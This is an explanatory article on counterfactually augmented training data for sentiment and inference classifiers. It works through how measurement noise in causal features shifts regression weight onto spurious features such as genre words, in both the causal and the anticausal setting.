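# Noise in causal and spurious features as an explanation of the gains from counterfactual augmentation

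## Counterfactual edits and the gains to be explained

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers that pairs each original example with a copy that a person has edited as little as possible so that a different label applies. For example, an editor might turn an invented negative film review, "A dull horror film with a wretched script," into a positive one, "A gripping horror film with a superb script." The editor keeps the word "horror" because a horror film can be good or bad, so a classifier trained on both versions sees the word once with each label.

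Classifiers learn to treat words like "horror" as signs of a bad review, which works for film reviews but may fail for reviews of restaurants or hair dryers. Training on CAD has sometimes given higher accuracy on text from new sources than training on the same number of unedited examples. One explanation of this gain, which researchers have worked out in simple linear models, is based on noise in the features that a classifier uses.

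### Collecting the edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method and built the first dataset in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They started from IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative. To keep the editing manageable, they dropped the longest fifth of the reviews, then drew 2,500 at random from the training portion, half of them positive.

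The editors were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers admitted only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. They gave each review to two workers and told them to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They dropped the 60 reviews for which neither revision passed and kept one revision of each of the others, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The CAD of about 3,400 reviews consists of the 1,707 training originals and their revisions.

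In one real pair, the original reviewer called the film *Election* "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". The editor changed this to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" and kept "thriller-drama", but put it in sarcastic quotation marks. Other editors inserted a word such as "predictable", or changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

Rationales are the words that a person edits or marks as deciding the label, and all other words are non-rationales. Which words count as rationales depends partly on who does the editing. When Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton compared the two revisions of each review, the positions that both workers had changed made up only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. The figure was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest, evidently because there are several ways to reverse the label of a long review.

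The same team collected edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The workers changed one sentence in each pair and left the other alone.

### Why the pooled data break the link

A small example shows how pooling affects a genre word. Suppose "horror" occurs in 5 of 50 positive reviews and 15 of 50 negative ones. The label is coded as +1 or −1, and the word as 1 when present and 0 when absent.

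The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. "Horror" occurs in a fifth of the reviews, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means, so it is positive when they rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. Because the label has mean zero here, its covariance with "horror" is (5 − 15)/100 = −0.10.

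Linear regression predicts the label as a weighted sum of features, using the weights that minimize the average squared error, called least-squares weights. With a single feature, the weight is the feature's covariance with the label divided by the feature's variance, here −0.10/0.16 = −0.625. The predicted label is therefore 0.625 lower for a review that contains the word than for one that does not.

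If editors now flip the sentiment of all 100 reviews but leave "horror" in place, the word occurs in 15 positive and 5 negative revisions. Its covariance with the label is +0.10, and a regression on the revisions alone would give it a positive weight. In the combined pool of 200, the word occurs in 20 positive and 20 negative reviews, so both the covariance and the weight are zero. This holds whatever the counts, because any word the editors leave alone appears with label +1 in one member of the pair and −1 in the other, so the products cancel.

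The experimental results closely match the tally. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a support vector machine (SVM), which here scores a review by a weighted sum of its words. After training on 1,707 original reviews, it correctly classified 80.0% of original test reviews but only 51.0% of revised ones, about as good as guessing. After training on the revisions alone, it correctly classified 91.2% of revised reviews but only 58.3% of originals. Training on the pooled data gave 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revised reviews. In linear models trained on either half, "horror", "script" and "minutes" were among the strongest signs of a negative review, and "romantic" was among the signs of a positive one. These words stopped predicting sentiment in the pooled data.

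The researchers also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews to see how well the remaining words could predict the label. Three of the simpler classifiers reached 57.8% to 60.2% accuracy on the intact test reviews, where guessing gives 50%, so the remaining text carried some information about the label even though it was compatible with either one. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 49.2% on the same task.

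### Causal features, spurious features and interventions

A causal feature, which some papers call "core" or "robust", is one whose link to the label holds across data sources. For example, "wretched" expresses a low opinion of a film, a meal or a toaster. A spurious feature, such as "horror", predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label may weaken or reverse in other data. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews could disappear for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

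A causal graph can show why genre and label are correlated. In such a graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. For film reviews, we can draw an unseen background factor, such as the kind of production, with one arrow to the genre words and another to the opinion words, and then an arrow from the opinion words to the label. No arrow joins genre to label, so the two are correlated only because they share the background factor.

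An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. An editor who replaces "wretched" with "superb" does roughly this, because the editor now determines the opinion words instead of the kind of production.

Causation between a review's words and its label can run in either direction. When an annotator reads a finished review and then labels it, the words cause the label, which is the causal setting. In the anticausal setting, the label stands for what the reviewer thought before writing, so it causes the words. Both descriptions suit film reviews, and Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues analyse each.

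### The gains at equal size

In-domain accuracy is the share of correct answers on unseen examples from the source of the training data, here IMDb. Out-of-domain accuracy is the same measure on data from another source. In both papers, the other sources were Twitter posts, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of goods such as appliances and software. For the second paper, the researchers balanced each of these test sets so that half the examples were positive and guessing would score 50%.

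The relevant comparison is with the original-only baseline, the same model trained on an equal number of unedited reviews. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues report results for both the augmented model and this baseline with four classifiers. These are the SVM, BERT, naive Bayes, which combines the evidence of single words, and a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions. All figures are percentages, and every model was trained on about 3,400 reviews.

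| Test source | Classifier | Original-only | CAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | SVM | 81.9 | 85.6 | 3.7 |
| Yelp | Naive Bayes | 82.3 | 86.3 | 4.0 |
| Yelp | BiLSTM | 72.0 | 73.7 | 1.7 |
| Yelp | BERT | 84.3 | 86.6 | 2.3 |
| Amazon | SVM | 74.5 | 79.3 | 4.8 |
| Amazon | Naive Bayes | 74.3 | 78.6 | 4.3 |
| Amazon | BiLSTM | 68.9 | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Amazon | BERT | 80.0 | 83.3 | 3.3 |
| Twitter | SVM | 63.1 | 66.8 | 3.7 |
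| Twitter | Naive Bayes | 63.7 | 72.4 | 8.7 |
| Twitter | BiLSTM | 50.7 | 58.2 | 7.5 |
| Twitter | BERT | 72.6 | 82.8 | 10.2 |

Models trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) did better in all twelve comparisons. On the original IMDb test reviews, the effect of CAD was mixed. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.7% for the SVM and from 90.2% to 88.5% for BERT, but rose from 82.4% to 86.1% for naive Bayes.

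The training sets being compared should be equal in size because adding 1,707 revisions to 1,707 originals doubles the amount of data, and more text of any kind tends to help. An SVM trained on the 1,707 originals alone scored 79.9% on Yelp. It scored 81.9% when trained on twice as many originals and 85.6% when trained on CAD. Of the 5.7 points gained with CAD, 2.0 were therefore available from unedited reviews. In natural language inference, controlling for size can remove the gain altogether, as Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* when they compared edits with similar amounts of unedited data.

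The largest gain in the table, BERT's 10.2 points on Twitter, is somewhat suspect. It is measured from a baseline of 72.6%, but BERT scored 76.4% on Twitter after training on only half as many originals. In the first paper, which used the unbalanced version of the Twitter data, the baseline was 79.3% and CAD reached 82.9%, a gain of 3.6 points. The CAD score was nearly the same in both papers, so almost all of the difference in gains comes from the baseline. The table gives one figure per comparison and no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

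The gains also depend on the test sets. On Amazon reviews, the gain for naive Bayes was 15.7 points in the first paper and 4.3 in the second, after the balancing. An explanation of CAD should first account for the gains of roughly two to five points that recur across classifiers on Yelp and Amazon, and then for the extremes.

These gains depend on how people edit the texts, and adding copies with flipped labels is not enough to produce them. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also built training sets of the same size with four style-transfer programs, which try to reverse a text's sentiment while preserving its content. On Amazon, all sixteen combinations of program and classifier scored below the original-only baseline. Some combinations beat it on Twitter and Yelp, but none matched CAD.

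### Results with current language models

The two papers appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020 and 2021, and their classifiers are small by today's standards. In much of the recent work that *COFFEQA* (2026) surveys, a large language model, rather than a person, writes the edits, and a smaller model trains on them. *SALAD* (2025) describes one version, in which the large model is given a simple prompt to change the words that bear directly on the label.

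When a language model writes the edits instead of a person, the reasoning is often the same as in the "horror" tally. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds two-word phrases that predict the label. A large model then writes minimally edited examples in which the same phrase occurs with a conflicting label, so that the phrase alone no longer favours either label.

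Recent results are harder to compare with those in the table above. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns classifiers that judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. Adding edits to the original training data raised ordinary test accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, and accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. The second gain is much larger, but a model trained on edited pairs could be expected to do better on such pairs, and the test pairs do not come from a new source. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that augmentation generally improved accuracy on human-made counterfactuals in a topic-classification task across several languages. The paper treats these counterfactuals as out-of-distribution data, although they too are edited versions of existing text rather than text from a new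 source.

The experiments in *Macro* (2026) used Gemma3-12B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original examples already achieved most of the improvement over the untuned model, which left little for the edits to add. Edits from the paper's own method still helped on both of its datasets, while those from a rival method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. The test examples came from the original datasets, so the result is more relevant to the quality of the edits than to transfer to new text.

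None of these experiments both uses a size-matched baseline and tests on a new source. The figures for the older classifiers are therefore still the clearest measure of the gain, and current models may not gain as much.

### The noise account

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues explain the gains with the noise account, in which a model receives only noisy versions of the causal features and so puts some weight on spurious features that help make up for the lost information. Editing the causal features breaks the association between the label and the spurious features, which removes that weight and with it a source of error on new data.

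"Noise" here means measurement noise, a random error between a feature's true value and the value the model sees. A written review has no such error, since every word is on the page, but the researchers argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents the words' meanings imperfectly, which has a similar effect. For example, a model that represents "wretched" poorly would rely more on "horror". They call the analysis speculative and acknowledge a gap between real text and the clearly defined variables of their linear models.

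A rise in out-of-domain accuracy cannot by itself confirm the noise account, because other changes to the training data could also produce one. For instance, edited reviews bring new wording as well as new labels, and Huang, Liu and Bowman found that the improvement from adding edits went together with a greater variety of word sequences. Showing that the noise account explains a particular gain requires evidence that the model relied on spurious features before the edits were added, that noise in the causal features caused this reliance, and that the edits ended it.

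## Deriving how noise in a causal feature moves weight to a spurious one

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues derive the noise account from a model with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a hidden common cause. For film reviews, x₁ could stand for how favourable the opinion words are, x₂ for how far the genre words lean towards romance and away from horror, and z for the kind of production. The label y is a number, more like a star rating than a choice between positive and negative. Three equations connect them:

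x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u_y

The coefficients a, b and c set the strength of each link. The u terms represent independent random variation with mean zero. For example, two films of the same kind can earn different opinions, and u₁ accounts for the difference. u₁ is part of the true value of x₁, not measurement noise. The researchers assume that z and the u terms follow normal distributions, but the weights derived below depend only on variances and covariances.

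The running example sets all three coefficients to 1, along with the variances of z, u₁, u₂ and u_y.

### The weights without noise

In the running example, each feature has a variance of 2, because z and the feature's own variation contribute 1 each. The features share only z, so their covariance is 1. The label is x₁ plus variation unrelated to either feature, so its covariance with x₁ is the variance of x₁, or 2. Its covariance with x₂ is the covariance of the two features, or 1.

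The spurious feature therefore predicts the label. A regression on x₂ alone would give it a weight of 1/2, which is its covariance with the label divided by its variance.

A regression on both features finds weights w₁ and w₂ that leave errors uncorrelated with each feature. If the errors still rose or fell with a feature, a change in that feature's weight would reduce them. This condition gives two equations:

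w₁ Var(x₁) + w₂ Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(x₁, y)

w₁ Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂ Var(x₂) = Cov(x₂, y)

With the numbers from the running example, they become 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In the general model, the covariance of x₁ with the label is a times the variance of x₁, and the covariance of x₂ with the label is a times the covariance of the features. Setting w₁ = a and w₂ = 0 satisfies both equations, and no other weights do unless the features are perfectly correlated. The weight on x₂ is zero because subtracting ax₁ from the label leaves only u_y, which is uncorrelated with x₂.

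### The weights with noise in the causal feature

Now suppose that the model receives x₁ + e instead of x₁, where e is measurement noise with variance s, independent of everything else. The variance of the observed feature rises from 2 to 2 + s. The covariances stay the same, because e is unrelated to both x₂ and the label. The two equations are now:

(2 + s)w₁ + w₂ = 2

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

From the second equation, w₂ = (1 − w₁)/2. Putting this into the first and doubling both sides gives (4 + 2s)w₁ + 1 − w₁ = 4, and therefore:

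w₁ = 3/(3 + 2s)

w₂ = s/(3 + 2s)

| Noise variance s | Weight on causal feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Growing without limit | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0.5 |

At s = 3 the two features count equally, and beyond that the spurious one counts for more. As s grows, the observed causal feature becomes useless, so the weight on x₂ approaches 0.5, the weight it gets when it is the only feature.

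The weight on the causal feature falls because a weight of 1 would carry all of the noise into the predictions. A smaller weight w₁ lets in less noise but leaves a share 1 − w₁ of x₁ unused. The spurious feature x₂ can partly replace that share because it rises and falls with x₁. In the running example, x₁ is on average half a unit higher for each unit of x₂, so w₂ is half of 1 − w₁.

Suppose s = 1 and the opinion words in two reviews both give an observed value of 1. That value could come from a mildly favourable review, or from a neutral one with an upward error. If the genre words give x₂ = 2 in one review and x₂ = −2 in the other, the predicted labels are 1.0 and 0.2, because the genre words shift the estimate of how favourable the opinion really was.

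This reliance on genre lowers the error on new data from the same source. At s = 1, the average squared error is 1.67 if the regression uses only the noisy causal feature and 1.60 if it uses both. With a noise-free x₁, it would be 1.00. The spurious feature therefore removes only about a tenth of the error that the noise adds, yet it gets a third as much weight as the causal feature.

For other coefficients and variances, let R be the variance in x₁ that x₂ cannot predict, which is 1.5 in the running example. The weight on the causal feature is then aR/(R + s). The weight on the spurious feature is as/(R + s) times the average change in x₁ per unit of x₂. The spurious weight is nonzero only if the causal feature affects the label, the two features are correlated, and the causal feature is noisy. For a given amount of noise, the causal feature loses more of its weight when the two features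 are strongly correlated, because R is then small. The spurious weight has the same sign as the correlation, so a genre that tends to go with harsh opinions gets a negative weight, as "horror" did in the linear models.

The variance of u_y does not appear in either formula. Random errors in the labels would make predictions worse, but with enough data they would not move weight from one feature to the other.

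### Noise in the spurious feature

Noise in x₂ has a different effect. If its variance is t, the variance of the observed spurious feature becomes 2 + t, and solving the equations again gives:

w₁ = (3 + 2t)/(3 + 2s + 2t + st)

w₂ = s/(3 + 2s + 2t + st)

When s = 0, the weights remain 1 and 0 for any t, so adding noise to a feature that the regression was not using has no effect on them.

When s = 1, the causal and spurious weights are (3 + 2t)/(5 + 3t) and 1/(5 + 3t). They are 0.6 and 0.2 at t = 0, 0.625 and 0.125 at t = 1, and approach 2/3 and 0 as t grows. Noise in the spurious feature moves weight back to the causal one, as Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues point out. The causal weight stays below 1 because this noise does not restore the information lost to the noise in x₁. The error on data from the same source rises from 1.60 towards 1.67.

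A model that represents opinion words imperfectly probably does the same to genre words, so equal noise in both features (t = s) is a useful case to examine. The spurious weight then peaks at about 0.13, when s is about 1.7, and declines as s increases further because x₂ has also become a poor predictor. The ratio of the spurious weight to the causal one is s/(3 + 2t), which stays below one half when t = s. The two weights are equal only when s = 3 + 2t.

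At least in this example, the model therefore relies heavily on the spurious feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the causal one. This is plausible for film reviews, because a reviewer usually names the genre outright but can express an opinion in many ways, including negation and sarcasm.

### Attenuation and incomplete control

Statisticians had described both effects long before they were applied to text classifiers. With a single feature, noise in that feature pulls its weight towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. In the running example, a regression on the noisy causal feature alone gives it a weight of 2/(2 + s), the true variance divided by the observed variance. This ratio, the reliability of the measurement, is 0.67 at s = 1 and 0.40 at s = 3.

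Correlations weaken in the same way. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that independent errors of observation make an observed correlation smaller than the true one, and adds that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can lessen the difference.

When researchers control for a badly measured variable, they remove only part of its influence, and the rest can show up as an effect of some other variable. In the extreme case, controlling for the measurement is no better than controlling for random numbers. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve common errors, including the belief that measurement error is harmless because it attenuates relationships and so makes estimates, at worst, cautious.

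Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, trace warnings about the problem back to the 1930s. They analyse two correlated predictors, only one of which affects the outcome, and derive the weight the irrelevant one receives as the sample grows. Their formula does not require normal distributions, and for the running example it gives s/(3 + 2s), the same as the derivation above.

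They also simulated 75 million datasets to see how often a standard significance test, which should have a 5% error rate, would wrongly declare the irrelevant predictor relevant. In one set of conditions, both predictors had a reliability of 0.90, which social scientists would consider very good, and the relevant one explained half the variance in the outcome. With the most strongly correlated predictors, the error rate was 16% for samples of 50 and 99% for samples of 1,000. The error rate rose with sample size because the irrelevant predictor's estimated weight converges to a nonzero value, which is easier to detect with more data.

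Two smaller simulations in the same paper are closer to text classification. In the first, the outcome had two categories, and Brunner and Austin fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a category. The relevant predictor had a reliability of 0.50, and the test wrongly indicated an effect of the irrelevant one in 957 of 1,000 datasets. In the second, the predictors also had only two values, like the presence or absence of a word, and the noise came from recording the wrong value. The same error occurred in 983 of 1,000 datasets. The movement of weight is therefore not limited to least squares or numerical labels.

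The problem also affected the policy debate over Head Start, an American preschool program. Early analyses found that children who attended its summer version did worse on an educational test than children who did not, even after the analysts controlled for socioeconomic status. Critics replied that the analysts had measured socioeconomic status with error and so had not fully controlled for it. As Brunner and Austin recount, later analyses that allowed for the error ruled out any harm. In this example, socioeconomic status is x₁, attendance is x₂ and the test score is y.

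Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give an example with a reliability of 0.40, the same as x₁ at s = 3. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, a false link between ice cream sales and deaths remained after controlling for the ratings.

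### Many features and unlimited data

A text classifier has thousands of features, and the same reasoning extends to any number of them. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give the standard formula for the least-squares weights:

(Σz + Σu)⁻¹ Σz β

β is the list of true coefficients, with zeros for the spurious features. Σz is a table of the variances and covariances of the true features (z in the paper), and Σu is the same for the noise. The exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, and multiplying by it is analogous to dividing. Without noise, the two copies of Σz cancel and leave β. With two features, the formula gives the weights derived above.

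With many features, the lost weight need not go to a spurious one. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) says that weight tends to shift from features with more measurement error to related features with less. If a model represents "wretched" poorly, some of the word's weight may shift to "dull", which would do no harm on restaurant reviews. How much shifts to "horror" depends on how many better-measured opinion words are available.

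Khani and Liang studied predictions about people, where the extra feature is membership of a group, such as a race or sex. In their model, a person's true characteristics completely determine the outcome and group membership has no effect. The regression uses group membership and noisy measurements of the characteristics, with the same amount of noise for everyone. Even with unlimited data, it puts weight on membership whenever the groups differ on average in the characteristics that affect the outcome. For a single characteristic with a coefficient of 1, if the noise variance equals the characteristic's variance within each group, the weight on membership is half the difference between the group averages.

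They then added noise to real data on crime rates in US communities, the grades of law students and the grades of secondary-school pupils, leaving group membership free of noise, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of each dataset. In the datasets where the groups had different averages, the weight on membership rose with the noise. Male and female law students had similar averages, and noise did not create a gap in average error between them. The linear model did not strictly hold in any of these datasets, so the result does not depend on its assumptions being exactly met. However, the researchers added the noise themselves, so the experiment is evidence of what noise does but does not measure how much noise a text classifier faces.

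Khani and Liang also show that noise makes the best predictor depend on the source of the data. Without noise, the weights in the running example are 1 and 0, and they depend only on the effect of x₁ on the label. With noise, both weights also depend on the covariance between the features, which may differ in another source. The best regression on noisy features for film reviews can therefore be wrong for reviews of hair dryers.

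### Whether the features of a text are noisy

The algebra is correct, but applying it to text depends on the analogy that Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues draw between imperfect learned representations and noisy measurements. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* offers some support for this analogy. Its examples of features measured with error include text converted into word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

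The analogy as stated does not cover all of the paper's classifiers. The SVM and naive Bayes use word counts from each review, weighted by how rare the words are, and learn no representation. Yet they gained more from CAD on Yelp and Amazon than either neural network did.

A broader version of the argument could include them. If the causal feature is the reviewer's opinion rather than the words, word counts measure it crudely. The phrase "not good" adds to the count of "good", and a word that never occurred in training contributes nothing. Khani and Liang treat a missing feature as one with infinite noise, and they note a connection between noise and regularisation, the penalty on large weights that such classifiers often include. The broader version is harder to test, because almost any shortcoming of a classifier could count as noise.

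The derivation also assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to the other features. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) divides the error in a machine-learned measurement into measurement noise, which can differ between two identical inputs, and model error, which is the gap between the learned function and the correct one. A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same representation every time, so its errors are almost entirely model error. These errors may well depend on genre, such as when the classifier has seen "wretched" mostly in horror reviews. Yu and colleagues warn that when errors are correlated with other variables, nobody can predict the direction of the bias without knowing how the errors arise.

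Whether weight moves to genre depends on what information the representation loses. Suppose each film's record held only the average opinion for a group of films. If individual films varied around that average in ways unrelated to genre, genre would gain no weight. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating a treatment's effect while controlling for a learned representation of a text or image. The representation causes bias only if it discards information that matters both for the outcome and for who receives the treatment. Similarly, a network could discard most of a film review's text without shifting weight to genre, as long as genre could not help recover what was lost about the opinion.

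The length of a review could matter too, because most reviews express their opinion more than once. In the running example, k observations of x₁ with independent noise are as good as one observation with noise variance s/k. With ten observations at s = 3, the spurious weight falls from 0.33 to 0.08. *Causal Inference with Noisy and Missing Covariates via Matrix Factorization* (2018) proves a general version, in which the bias in a linear regression disappears as noisy measurements of the same hidden causes accumulate, as long as the added measurements stay informative enough. Errors shared by all the observations do not average out. For example, a classifier that cannot recognise sarcasm will misread every sarcastic phrase in a review.

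Two theoretical papers compare the noise in causal and spurious features for models that learn their own representations, though neither defines noise quite as the running example does. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) considers how much each feature varies relative to its strength. If this ratio is much smaller for the spurious feature, the network's output on typical examples early in training depends almost entirely on that feature, even when the causal one is the better predictor. In *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training is sure to produce useful causal features only when the "core noise", the part of the label that the causal features do not determine, is smaller than the noise in the spurious features. Core noise corresponds to u_y in the running example, where it has no effect on the weights. It matters in *Freeze then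 Train* because the label influences the spurious features. These results make it more plausible that relative noise governs what networks learn, but they do not establish that imperfect representations act like measurement error.

One possible check on the analogy with measurement noise is to compare networks trained on different amounts of text. Ordinary measurement noise stays the same however many examples researchers collect, but a learned representation should improve with more text. On the simplest reading of the analogy, a network that learns from scratch should have noisier features than a pretrained one, and should therefore rely more on genre and gain more from the edits. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues trained their BiLSTM from random word representations, while BERT had already learned from a large body of text. Yet BERT gained more on all three new sources, by 0.6 points on Yelp,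 0.8 on Amazon and 2.7 on Twitter. This is only weak evidence against the simple reading, because the differences on Yelp and Amazon are small and BERT's baseline on Twitter is doubtful. A network with very noisy features would also have trouble using the opinion words after the edits, which would limit its gain.

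## Repeating the derivation when the label causes the features

The doubts about measurement noise matter less if the label causes the features. In the causal setting, a regression gives the genre words no weight unless the opinion words are measured with noise. In the anticausal setting, it gives weight to both even when every word is measured exactly, because each is an imperfect sign of what the reviewer thought.

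### When the label comes first

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) determines the causal direction by whether people produced the text or the label first, and classes review sentiment as anticausal. Classifying the intent behind a message is anticausal if the writers declared their intent beforehand, and causal if other people inferred it afterwards.

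By this test, the revised reviews in CAD are anticausal even if the originals are not, because each worker began with a target label and changed the words to fit it.

Some reviewers may work out their opinion while writing, which would make the words a cause of the rating. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review and compared the star rating with two predictions. One was the average over all sentences, which they took as a sign that the writer had weighed the evidence before deciding. The other was the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, which matches how people tend to remember emotional experiences. They concluded that the opinion had come first when the second prediction was closer to the rating, as it was for 44% of the Yelp reviews, 46% of the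 Amazon reviews and 61% of a set of app reviews. They could not ask the reviewers how they had reached their ratings, so these percentages are reliable only if the psychological theory behind them is right. The results suggest that a typical review dataset mixes the two settings.

The direction of causation can affect which remedies work. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers whose predictions would stay the same if only an irrelevant property of the text changed. In its anticausal example, where the label causes the text, the classifier predicts a film review's star rating and the irrelevant property is genre. The classifier's predictions must then be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same rating. In its causal example, the classifier predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the irrelevant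 property is the review's sentiment. If a hidden common cause links sentiment to the votes, the predictions must be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. The two requirements generally conflict, so a training penalty designed for one setting may discard useful information in the other.

Editing should be less sensitive to the causal direction. Kaushik and colleagues argue that editing breaks the link between the label and the spurious feature in both settings. In the anticausal setting, they treat the edit as an intervention on the label, where the editor supplies the review that would have existed if the opinion had been the opposite.

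### Reliance without measurement noise

In the anticausal graph, the hidden common cause z has arrows to the label y and to a second hidden trait, q. The label has an arrow to x₁, and q has an arrow to x₂. For film reviews, y could be the reviewer's opinion and q the film's genre, so x₁ again stands for the opinion words and x₂ for the genre words. Although x₁ is now an effect of the label, it is still the causal feature because its link to the label holds across data sources.

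With all coefficients and variances set to 1, as in the running example, each feature has variance 3 and the two features have covariance 1. The label has covariance 2 with x₁ and 1 with x₂. The conditions for the least-squares weights become 3w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, which give w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.125.

The spurious feature now has a fifth of the causal feature's weight, although neither feature has any measurement noise. In the causal setting, the same ratio would require measurement noise with a variance of 0.6. The difference comes from u₁, the variation in x₁ that the label does not explain. Two reviewers with the same opinion can choose stronger or milder words, so the words leave some doubt about the opinion. Genre reduces that doubt because it shares a cause with the opinion. If u₁ were zero, the words would reveal the opinion exactly and the weight on genre would be zero.

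Adding measurement noise with variance s to x₁ raises its variance to 3 + s and doesn't change the covariances. The weights are then 5/(8 + 3s) and (1 + s)/(8 + 3s).

| Noise variance s | Weight on causal feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Growing without limit | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0.33 |

Weight therefore moves in the same direction as in the causal setting, as Kaushik and colleagues show for the general model. Noise in the spurious feature, x₂, moves weight back toward x₁. If x₂ has measurement noise with variance 1 and x₁ has none, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 0.64 and 0.09. In the causal setting, noise in x₂ had no effect unless x₁ was noisy too.

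The 1 in the numerator of the spurious weight is the variance of u₁. This variance and s appear in the formulas only as a sum, so a reviewer's varied wording and a model's errors in representing it have the same effect on a regression. This makes the explanation easier to apply to text, because the SVM and naive Bayes classifiers, which learn no representation that could be noisy, would still rely on genre if opinion words are an imperfect sign of opinion. It also makes a gain from CAD weaker evidence of measurement noise, because a model that represents every word perfectly could show the same gain.

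### The trade-off in its simplest form

A smaller model shows what determines the balance between the two features. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and each feature has a mean of μ times the label and a variance of σ². The features are independent given the label. Here μ measures how strongly a feature responds to the label, and σ² measures how much it varies for other reasons.

If the variation is normally distributed, a feature value x changes the log-odds of a positive label by 2μx/σ². (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive label to that of a negative one.) This change is the squared distance of x from −μ minus its squared distance from μ, divided by 2σ². Because the features are independent given the label, their contributions add, so the best classifier weights each feature in proportion to μ/σ².

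Least-squares weights have the same proportions. Let both means be 1, and let the variances be 2 for the causal feature and 1 for the spurious one. The total variances are 3 and 2, because the label adds 1 to each, and all the covariances are 1. The least-squares conditions are 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. If both variances were 1, each feature would have a weight of 1/3. Adding measurement noise with a variance of 1 to the causal feature therefore gives the spurious feature twice the causal feature's weight.

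With normal variation, a classifier that used only the causal feature would be right 76% of the time on data from the same source, and one that also used genre, the spurious feature, would be right 89% of the time. Ordinary training therefore strongly favors using genre here. In the running example for the causal setting, by contrast, the spurious feature removed only about a tenth of the error that the noise added.

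More opinion words would reduce the reliance on the spurious feature but not eliminate it. With ten causal features like the one above and one spurious feature, each causal weight is 0.07 and the spurious weight is 0.14. The spurious feature still has twice the weight of any one opinion word, but the opinion words together have five times the weight of the spurious feature.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses a model of this kind and points out that the direction of causation cannot be recovered from its data. The log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the features, as they also are in a logistic regression where the features cause the label. Determining which setting applies to a dataset therefore requires finding out how people produced the texts and labels.

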